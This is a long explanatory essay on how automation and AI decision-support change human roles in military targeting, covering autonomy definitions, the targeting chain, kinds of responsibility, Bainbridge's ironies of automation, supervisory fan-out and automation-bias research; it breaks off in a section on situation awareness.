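# How autonomous technologies change human roles, and the responsibility gaps that follow in weapons targeting

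## Automation, targeting and the kinds of responsibility

Armed forces are automating much of the work involved in a strike. Software sorts surveillance data, proposes targets, matches munitions to them and estimates the damage afterwards. Some weapons can also find and attack a target without anyone directing them at the time. People remain in the process, but their jobs change to setting up the systems, watching them, approving their output and answering for what happens.

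Officials usually describe this as a change in tools that doesn't change who is responsible. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lyngaas (2026) reported the remark for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, along with a Pentagon official's statement that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. Lyngaas's sources said that AI tools in the same war went through data and flagged potential targets far faster than any person could.

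People keep all of the responsibility even though a machine does part of the work. Whether that is fair to them, or to the people being bombed, depends on what the humans now do and on what "responsible" means. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human-rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In her testimony, covered by Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), she said that a person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendations.

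### Automation and autonomy

Automation means having a machine do something a person used to do, which can be a simple task. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. He said staff used to do the same work in eight or nine systems, moving detections from place to place by hand. Maven automates this step by putting a detection straight into a workflow for military leaders to consider, without making the decision to attack.

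Autonomy is the degree to which a system performs a given task without a person's input at the time. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues distinguish two senses of the word. Self-sufficiency means the machine can do the task unaided. Self-directedness means it is free of outside control while it does the task, which in practice depends on what people permit. The early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could do a good deal by themselves, but failure would have been so serious that NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. Over-trust is the reverse, where people let a machine operate freely in a situation it isn't able to handle.

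Trusting a weapon too much is a more frightening mistake than trusting it too little, and it is always partly a human mistake, because someone gave the weapon permission to act. An inquiry that concludes only that "the system failed" has examined what the machine could do, but still has to establish who let the machine do it and on what evidence.

Autonomy also describes how a machine performs a particular task in a particular setting, not the machine as a whole. A thermostat can control a house's temperature without help, as Bradshaw and colleagues point out, but it is not designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. A drone might likewise fly itself home but depend on a person to choose what to hit, so the phrase "autonomous drone" means almost nothing unless the writer names the task. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, came to a similar view and recommended that the department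 stop debating "levels of autonomy". The board reasoned that a mission consists of many functions running at once, and that each can have a different division of labour between person and computer at any given moment.

### Weapons that attack and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The US military's definition is nearly identical, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that it depends on the human operator's role rather than the technology's sophistication. Such a weapon need not contain any AI. Some classifications include landmines, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An autonomous weapon does need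 a target profile that people wrote beforehand, and sensors whose data can be compared with it.

No treaty defines lethal autonomous weapon systems. The closest thing to a definition is a text that a United Nations expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), doubts that this gives a workable way to tell which systems count. Earlier drafts referred to components that were "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a candidate target, another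 may confirm it and a third element may fire, and these parts can swap roles between attacks. Under the looser wording that was adopted, equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon might then count as part of one. In November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, without settling whether it will be binding.

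An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to decide on. It may also describe a situation or predict what an enemy will do. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects targets without human intervention, which the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats as the core of the definition.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems require different skills from their users. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, so its user must judge in advance how it will behave where it is deployed. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it, so that person must be able to challenge or reject the output.

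War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* gives a reason to doubt that decision support is the milder case. A fire-and-forget missile carries out a decision that someone has already made, whereas decision-support software influences the decision itself.

A post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which does not state the ICRC's official position, goes further and denies that machines take over attack decisions at all. People write the control software, so the choice is between a decision that a human makes live and a decision process that humans defined earlier. This seems right about where the decision comes from, but it is less helpful for identifying who should answer for it, since a programmer, an officer who set the target profile and an operator who switched the weapon on may each have contributed to it. Diplomats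 have also distinguished between these contributions. Under an earlier draft of the UN formula, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon could still count as autonomous when a human operator had set the parameters of its targets.

Militaries use three labels for a person's role in an attack. A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot attack until that person acts, "on the loop" when the system attacks by itself but the person watches and can halt it, and "out of the loop" when the system selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. The labels describe how a system is being used, which a crew can change in seconds. The American Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator must order each engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages on its own.

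The shorthand is also less informative about decision support than it appears. In April 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said, "Humans are always in the loop in this process," according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. When software only advises, a human is in the loop by definition. The phrase leaves open how the target got onto the screen, what the software left out, and how long anyone looked at the target.

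### The targeting chain

The targeting chain, which the military also calls the kill chain, is the sequence of steps and people from intelligence to strike and damage assessment. Its exact form varies between armed forces. Blanchard and Bruun condense American, NATO and Australian doctrine into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* gives a more useful guide to the people involved, though it is a journalist's description and not doctrine. The table below combines the two accounts and fills in the last steps from general military practice.

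| Step | Who does it | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The commander sets the aim and asks for options | Little yet; Blanchard and Bruun think AI support here is more aspiration than fact |
| Intelligence | An intelligence directorate collects satellite images, intercepted signals and other data, and keeps "no-strike" lists of places such as schools | Detect objects in images; combine sources |
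| Target nomination | Intelligence analysts put targets forward; a "weaponeer" matches each one to a munition | Propose and rank targets; suggest munitions |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | A military lawyer advises the commander; targeting staff estimate harm to civilians | Map nearby infrastructure for the estimate |
| Approval | The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves; plans and operations staff turn the result into orders | Move the target through the approval workflow |
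| Strike | An aircrew, drone crew or missile unit attacks | Track the target; an autonomous weapon selects and attacks at this step |
| Assessment | Intelligence staff judge the damage and whether to strike again | Compare images from before and after |

Targeting only partly follows this order. Steps overlap and run backwards, and an urgent target can pass through several of them in minutes. An autonomous weapon operates only at the strike itself, but decision-support tools can be used at almost any step, so a person may receive a machine's output that someone at an earlier step has already accepted.

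*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes an invented case of human approval in AI-assisted targeting. Software links an intercepted text message to a 30-year-old man. The analyst on shift cannot read the dialect, the duty translator is unavailable, and the machine translation contains the words "launching soon". A scoring system rates the man's likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten, which meets the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the rating. The system writes the intelligence report, and command quickly signs off and sends a surveillance drone. Airwars is a critic of these systems, and its story is not evidence of how often such things happen. A person with authority gives every approval in the story, but the commander approves a summary of evidence that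 nobody has read in full.

Review steps can also provide less of a check than the diagram implies. The lawyer advises but does not decide. The Pentagon created a centre of expertise on civilian harm under a 2022 plan. But in May 2026 its inspector general found that the wider effort had lost staff and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, Military Times reported.

### Five senses of "responsible"

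In February 2026, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, and a fence was built between them some time between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to preliminary findings reported by the *New York Times* and cited by Defense One. In May, Lyngaas wrote that the Pentagon was still investigating and that it was unclear whether AI had played any part.

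A simplified version, with the unknown facts assumed, makes it easier to reason about who is responsible. Suppose an agency's database lists a building as a barracks, but the building is now a school. Software uses the entry to rank the building as a high-priority target. An analyst confirms the target by checking the same database, a lawyer reads the file and sees no problem, a commander approves the strike, and a crew fires.

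*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the result. The stale entry, the software, the analyst, the commander and the crew all contributed. Both things and people can be causes, so the software can be responsible in this sense, though not in any of the others.

*Role responsibility* means the duties attached to a person's position, which exist before anything goes wrong. Somebody at the agency had the job of keeping the entry current, and the analyst had the job of checking it. The commander had a legal duty to minimise civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology the force was using.

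*Answerability* is the obligation to explain and justify what was done. The commander owes superiors, and arguably the families, an explanation even after doing everything properly. Software can make this obligation hard to meet. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the September hearing that it can be difficult to reconstruct how more complex systems produced a recommendation. The commander could then explain the approval, but not why the school ranked so high on the list.

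*Culpability* means deserving moral blame for the harm, and it depends on what a person knew, should have known and could have done. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the Minab investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system. The commander is answerable but not culpable if there were good grounds to trust the file. If the analyst had a recent photograph of a playground and never opened it, the analyst may well be culpable.

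*Liability* means being legally subject to punishment or a duty to compensate. Either liability or blame can exist without the other. The analyst's carelessness might deserve blame but not meet the requirements for a criminal offence. A legal rule can also oblige a state to compensate the families without a finding that any individual behaved badly.

Other combinations are less obvious. If the lawyer never opened the file, but the file contained nothing to suggest a school, the lawyer neglected a duty and must answer for it. But the missile would have struck even if the lawyer had read the file, so it would be odd to blame the lawyer for the deaths and not just the negligence.

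Given these distinctions, the official position seems true but incomplete. The United States holds that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out. Campaigners for a ban partly agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the UN expert group, welcomed draft language under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. This shared position rules out machine responsibility but doesn't specify which person is responsible, or in what sense. An armed force can order an officer to take on duties or explain a strike, but an order cannot make the officer blameworthy. If everyone in the example reasonably relied on the step before, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the children's deaths, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

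## How automation changes an operator's work

In the school example, the analyst's job was to confirm a target that software had already ranked. Without the software, the analyst would have had to find the building among many others, work out what it was for and argue for putting it on a list. The job title is the same, but an analyst who only confirms the target is likely to know less about the building when deciding whether to object.

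People planning new technology often assume that a machine can take over one human task and leave the rest of the work as it was. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this assumption the substitution myth.

### From Fitts's list to its critics

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that included a list of 11 statements comparing people with machines. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. The machines of the day were better at responding quickly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines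 are better at". Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator.

Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and they recognised that training and the upkeep of skills might also matter. De Winter and Dodou (2011) recount this in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. The warning about later machines has proved sound, since armed forces now buy software to find patterns in images.

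Updating the list of what humans and machines each do better wouldn't satisfy its critics. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected the whole method of deciding "who does what", because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, drew a similar lesson from the grounding of the ship *Royal Majesty*, which they reconstructed from the crew's point of view. Buyers expect automation to reduce errors and work and to increase efficiency, but it also changes the crew's job.

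Bradshaw and colleagues write that when a designer automates part of a task, the person and the machine depend on each other in new ways, which someone has to manage. A household robot may do a chore by itself, but its owner must set the goal, watch its progress and correct it. Software meant to free a person's attention can give them more to track. It can also leave them with too little context to make a decision, even when it was meant to reduce how much they need to know.

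Automation does not necessarily reduce the total amount of work. Woods and Erik Hollnagel proposed a "law of stretched systems", under which people use any improvement to work at a new intensity and tempo. This seems likely to happen in targeting. According to Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), NATO members learned in the Balkans, in Libya and again at the start of the campaign against Islamic State how easily they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. A command that is short of prepared targets will probably use faster software to prepare more of them, and the time spent on each may not rise.

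De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend Fitts's list as a good scientific theory of which functions get automated, since organisations tend to automate whatever a machine does better. They add that many of the more elaborate alternatives have been tried only in laboratories. This defence is compatible with the criticism, because the list may predict quite well which tasks an armed force will give to software and still be a poor guide to the work its analysts will then have.

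### Four functions in a target-nomination cell

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes the change in more detail by dividing a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function to its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a system might collect data with almost no human help but leave the decision entirely to a person.

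The table below applies the model to a target-nomination cell, a staff that develops targets and submits them for approval. The "before" column draws on Ekelhof, who studied NATO doctrine, attended targeting courses and exercises, and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. The other columns describe an invented but plausible system that heavily automates the first two functions, partly automates the third, and automates only the paperwork for the fourth.

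| Function | Before: what people do | After: what software does | After: what people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | At least three technicians follow one drone's video feed; analysts count what they see and type it into a spreadsheet | Detects and labels objects across many feeds | Choose the feeds and the kinds of object to look for; spot bad labels and failed sensors |
| Analysing it | Analysts combine sources to learn what a site does for the enemy, then check that the intelligence is still correct | Links reports and scores each candidate against a profile | Set the profile and the threshold; test scores against evidence the software did not use |
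| Deciding | Staff debate which candidates fit the commander's aims and the law, and rank them | Produces a ranked list | Accept, reorder or reject entries; ask what is missing |
| Acting | Staff write the target file and present it to a board | Fills in the file and sends it on | Vouch for the file and answer the board's questions |

The software in the table would relieve operators of much tedious work. Ekelhof reports that US analysts spent 80 percent of their time on chores such as looking, counting and typing, and that the military could process only 10 to 15 percent of its drone video, even with hundreds of people assigned to it. The Pentagon started Project Maven to automate this work.

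But every row also contains a new human task, and some of these are harder than the old ones. An analyst who watched the video knew roughly what was in it, but an analyst given a ranked list must know what the software discarded before asking what is missing. Labels cause a similar problem, because software that displays a label such as "hostile intent" has already done part of the analysis before the analyst begins.

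Ekelhof therefore thinks that software that selects what people see can influence a strike as much as automating weapon release, and possibly more. In the table's system, people still do nearly all of the acting and much of the deciding, but the list they see depends on the two functions they handed to software.

The model's main test of a design is its effect on people's mental workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills. It is less certain how well the model predicts those effects, and the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four functions are probably safer to use as a checklist of where work has changed than as a forecast of how well people will cope.

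### Objections to "levels of autonomy"

Parasuraman and colleagues assign a level of automation to each function. Many technology plans instead assign one level to a whole machine, based on a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone.

In 2012, a Defense Science Board task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics unanimously advised dropping the debate about levels. In the passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the task force complained that readers had misunderstood Sheridan's scale to mean that a person hands a complete task to a computer, that a vehicle operates at a single level, and that each level is harder to engineer than the last. The task force accepted that the scale could describe what happens in a system, but didn't think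 a development programme could use the levels as milestones. It also thought that arguing over definitions had wasted time and money, and might have fed fears of "unbounded autonomy".

Bradshaw and colleagues add seven objections. Using levels treats different kinds of work, such as reasoning, acting and cooperating, as equivalent, which brings back the substitution myth. The order of the levels is inconsistent, because it is often unclear which of two actions belongs higher. A level also means little without the task and its context, and ranking activities by level encourages people to picture simultaneous activities as a sequence. Levels leave out teamwork between people and machines, don't account for whether anyone can understand or use the system, and give designers too little guidance for writing software.

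The objection about the order of the levels matters most for targeting. Suppose one program hides nine-tenths of the video and lets an analyst choose freely from the rest, while another shows everything and recommends a single target. It is hard to say which is more autonomous. A rule that applied only above a certain level might well cover the program that recommends a target but not the one that hides most of the video.

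Splitting a task into four functions removes some of this difficulty, since an inspector can examine the filter and the recommendation separately. But the model still has an ordered scale within each function, and its progression from acquiring information to acting resembles the sequential picture that Bradshaw and colleagues warn about.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of what automation leaves for people to do is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She used "irony" for circumstances that produce the opposite of what one would expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, take her to mean a solution that makes a problem bigger, and they also apply the idea to training, procedures and design.

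Bainbridge describes two problems with designers trying to remove operators from a system because they think operators are unreliable. The designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running, and the operator is left with whatever tasks the designers couldn't automate. These tasks may have little in common, and often nobody has thought about how to support the person doing them. In a targeting cell, they would be the ambiguous cases, such as an intercepted message in an unfamiliar dialect or a building whose use has changed. Bainbridge thought that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

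The operator also loses practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the process swing back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, and people who learn it only in a classroom may never properly understand it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

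This weakened operator must then take over when the work is hardest. If a plant needs manual control, something has probably gone wrong and unusual actions are necessary, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator of an automated plant may have to take over in a hurry and act on minimal information.

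Asking the operator only to monitor doesn't solve the problem, because people are poor at watching for rare faults. Monitoring may also be impossible. The designer installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, taking in more factors at greater speed, so the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look broadly acceptable. It is also unclear why human judgment should be good enough to overrule the decisions if it wasn't good enough to make them.

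Bainbridge also described such a job as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to gain the skills that the responsibility requires. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Her last irony is that the most successful systems may require the most spending on training, because they need human help so rarely that their operators get almost no practice at work. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined. Written procedures can't cover every event either, so managers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't apply.

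Her remedies all have drawbacks. An operator could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The computer could make decisions in a way and at a speed that a person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Automatic shutdown is the straightforward answer when stopping is simple and cheap, but it cannot be used on an aircraft in flight.

Bainbridge's argument draws on laboratory studies and observations of industry, none of which concern intelligence analysts. Its point about lost practice seems to apply to them easily, since an analyst who stops studying raw video will presumably get worse at reading it. Its point about taking over in an emergency applies less well to planned strikes. A cell preparing a target for next week can usually stop the process by not attacking, while a pilot has no such easy way to stop. The cell has this option only if someone notices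 a reason to stop and commanders don't treat every delay as a failure. Against an incoming missile or a target about to disappear, the option may hardly exist.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Armed forces hope that automation will let one person supervise many machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, offer a way to estimate how many, which they call fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. The formula is:

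fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a drone can fly for 10 minutes unattended and then needs 2 minutes of attention. Each cycle lasts 12 minutes, so one operator can supervise 12 / 2 = 6 drones. If a proper check takes 6 minutes, the cycle lasts 16 minutes and the operator can fully supervise only 2 drones, since 16 / 6 is about 2.7.

In the same formula, cutting the check from 2 minutes to 1 raises the answer from 6 drones to 11, which makes it tempting to hurry. The formula doesn't account for whether a one-minute check is good enough to catch a mistake, so someone has to settle that before calculating anything.

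Even with accurate inputs, the result is an upper limit, because six two-minute checks leave the operator no spare time in the 12-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Under that limit, the operator in the example could supervise only four drones.

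The formula also assumes that the drones ask for help one at a time. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two drones need attention together, one of them waits. A drone waits too when the operator hasn't noticed that it is in trouble, either because there is too much to watch or because boredom has set in. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the calculation:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

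If each drone in the example waits 3 minutes on average, the predicted capacity is 10 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 3 drones, half the original figure. Cummings and Mitchell tested this in a simulation where one person supervised drones sent to destroy air defences. Including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, and most of the waiting occurred because operators lost track of the situation. When the system was highly automated and people handled only exceptions, the reduction was still 36 percent. Cummings and Mitchell regard even the corrected figure as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

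Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge other weaknesses. Each additional robot gives the operator more to remember, which slows every interaction, so the two inputs aren't independent of the result. Neglect time also depends partly on trust, because a nervous user intervenes early. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, attributes the overoptimistic predictions of older models to this mixture of machine ability and human behaviour. For example, a machine may be able to run safely for 4 minutes while its supervisor believes it can run for 10.

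Fan-out describes the control of vehicles, so applying it to a queue of proposed targets is an extrapolation. If anything, it probably overestimates how many targets a cell can handle, because a drone that drifts off course may eventually show up on a display, whereas a school labelled as a barracks can remain in a database without triggering any alarm.

### Duties stay while decisions move earlier

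An overloaded supervisor may no longer do much of the checking. The duty to check still doesn't pass to the software along with the task because, as Bradshaw and colleagues point out, people decide how much authority to delegate to a machine.

The law of armed conflict likewise requires attackers to do everything feasible to ensure that they attack only lawful targets, and to cancel or suspend an attack if circumstances change. In a 2018 post on the ICRC blog, Tim McFarland argues that an attacker may sometimes meet these obligations by relying on an autonomous weapon, while other situations may need a great deal of direct human involvement. An attacker who relies on a machine still has these obligations.

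A commander who asks a junior officer to check a target gains a second person with duties, who can refuse, ask questions and face punishment for carelessness, whereas delegating the check to software adds no such person. The commander must still ensure that the target is lawful, and also needs good grounds for trusting this software with this kind of target in this place. Developers may acquire new duties as well. Ekelhof expects responsibilities to shift towards them and towards senior officers, and she warns that accountability could be lost if nobody thinks the change through before introducing the technology. A commander can also keep a duty after losing the practical means of carrying it out, for example because targets arrive too quickly to check.

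People therefore still make decisions about an autonomous attack, but they make many of them earlier, when they write the software, set the target profile and activate the weapon. McFarland adds that the decision to attack may become broader and "more policy-like". For example, a commander might approve attacks on any vehicle that matches a description in a certain area until nightfall, rather than choosing a particular vehicle.

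Ekelhof shows that people make many targeting decisions well before a weapon is launched, even when the weapon isn't autonomous. In a NATO operation, political representatives approve broad sets of targets before the military targeting cycle begins, and the commander approves a prioritised list before anyone launches a weapon. She concludes that a debate limited to the moment of firing leaves out most of the decisions that matter. Her account mainly concerns deliberate targeting by Western forces, which leave themselves time for these steps.

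An early targeting decision relies on information that is old by the time of the attack. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre. A week later, the command centre may have moved and local people may have started to return. A target profile covers only the changes its writers foresaw, so any other change will be missed unless the weapon can detect it or a person is still watching.

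Readers of McFarland's post raised two further difficulties. One doubted that programmers could control a weapon that learns new behaviour after they have finished. Someone replied, accepting that developers would have to limit in advance what the weapon could learn, but leaving open whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review. Another reader questioned whether choosing a software design amounts to judging that a particular object is a military target. This objection seems fair, because the programmer's decision contributed to the attack, but the programmer may never have considered anything like the truck that the weapon eventually hits. The idea that automation moves decisions earlier helps locate the human choices behind an attack, but it doesn't show that anyone chose this particular result.

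### When a role really does disappear

Automation sometimes comes close to simply removing a job, although critics of the substitution myth can make it sound as though this never happens. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that some manufacturing work can reasonably aim to minimise human involvement. Some military aircraft release decoys automatically when their electronics detect jamming, and Ekelhof notes that the crew only flick a "consent" switch at the beginning of the mission. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, can search for a threat, track it and fire without further instructions, so nobody does those tasks during the engagement, even in a changed form.

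Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary when a failure develops within seconds, because a person would have no time to help. She added that if reliable automation was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

Decoys are an easy case because the task is narrow and a false alarm wastes little more than the decoys. The same reasoning is harder to accept for weapons that can hit the wrong aircraft, as a Patriot battery did in 2003 when it shot down a US Navy F-18 over Iraq. It also doesn't apply to planned strikes. Ekelhof leaves self-defence systems out of her analysis because their users have little time to plan and don't go through an elaborate targeting process. People in a nomination cell often have time to find out things that the software doesn't know.

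Some roles in the cell could nevertheless be removed without much loss, such as copying detections from one system to another. Copying doesn't ensure that an analyst examines each entry, because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If commanders want someone to examine the entries, they should assign that job explicitly and allow time for it.

The duties of a role can remain even after the role disappears. Passenger lifts used to have attendants, who worked the controls and made sure people got in and out safely. Almost all of those jobs have gone, and passengers now press the buttons themselves. Manufacturers, building owners and inspectors are now responsible for making sure the doors don't close on people, and they do most of their work before any passenger steps in.

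## Why people who supervise automation miss its errors

People assigned to check a machine can miss its errors even when the correct evidence is on the same screen. One common reason is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, instead of checking other evidence.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's recommendation despite better evidence against it. The analyst in the school example does this by accepting the label "barracks" without opening a recent photograph. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. This would happen if the software was also meant to warn of civilian buildings near a target, but gave no warning about a clinic across the road, and the analyst concluded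 that there was no clinic.

Carelessness explains only some missed errors. Supervisors' attention fades as they monitor, they come to trust reliable systems too much, and their skills and awareness decline when they don't use them. Sometimes they also have no time to check.

### Fading attention

Radar operators in the Second World War sometimes missed submarines late in a watch. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour.

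Automation gives people more of this kind of watching to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 87.5 percent or about 56 percent. For others, its reliability alternated between a high and a low level every ten minutes.

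After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability caught about 33 percent of its failures, compared with 82 percent for people whose routine's reliability kept changing. The constant group included people whose routine missed almost half of the malfunctions, so a bad system doesn't necessarily keep its users alert. People may get out of the habit of checking a system that behaves predictably, whether well or badly.

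People whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. The manual tasks seem to have drawn attention away from the gauges. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) similarly found that drivers using automation become less aware of their situation than manual drivers if they do something else at the same time.

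Having an analyst check targets and do nothing else would probably help, but the benefit is likely to be limited. Mackworth's volunteers also had only one task and still got worse at it within half an hour, and a shift in a targeting cell lasts much longer than that.

### Misplaced trust

Psychologist Linda Skitka tested whether an automated aid makes people miss things they would otherwise see. *Automation*, her report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that matches the one she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

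The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who never had an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when the true figure was 94 percent. Yet they evidently relied on it more than their own estimate justified. Students who said that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map also made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation doesn't show which came first.

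Alberdi (2009) warns that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of such errors and so about the remedy. Relying on a good system is often sensible. Suppose software is right 99 times out of 100 and a proper check takes five minutes. An analyst who checks 100 outputs will spend more than eight hours finding one mistake. Skipping any particular check is a reasonable bet, even though an analyst who skips them all will miss the mistake.

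More reliable software can make its users worse at catching errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

Telling people to be careful has had limited success. In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about errors of omission and commission. The students who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of six bad instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check. Ordering students to verify, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and adding a second crew member made no significant difference. None of these measures reduced errors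 of omission. Adding a "confirm you have checked" box to targeting software would probably help little.

### Holding people accountable

Officials often propose accountability as a safeguard, reasoning that people check more carefully if they must answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission.

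The evidence from professional pilots is weaker. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and varied whether they had to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. The pilots who said they felt accountable did better. An earlier report, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), likewise found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers didn't assign that feeling, and conscientious people may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

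Pilots already know that they will answer for a crash, which may be why an experimenter's demand for accountability added so little. Telling commanders again that humans remain responsible could add just as little. The student experiment also suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what people have to account for. If a cell's superiors ask only how many targets it processed, accountability may lead analysts to check less.

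### Declining skills and awareness

To catch an error, a supervisor must know what is going on, understand what it means and have some idea of what will happen next. Human-factors researchers call this situation awareness. Bainbridge's point about lost practice applies to this awareness as well as to manual skill, because people who no longer do a task stop collecting the information it required.

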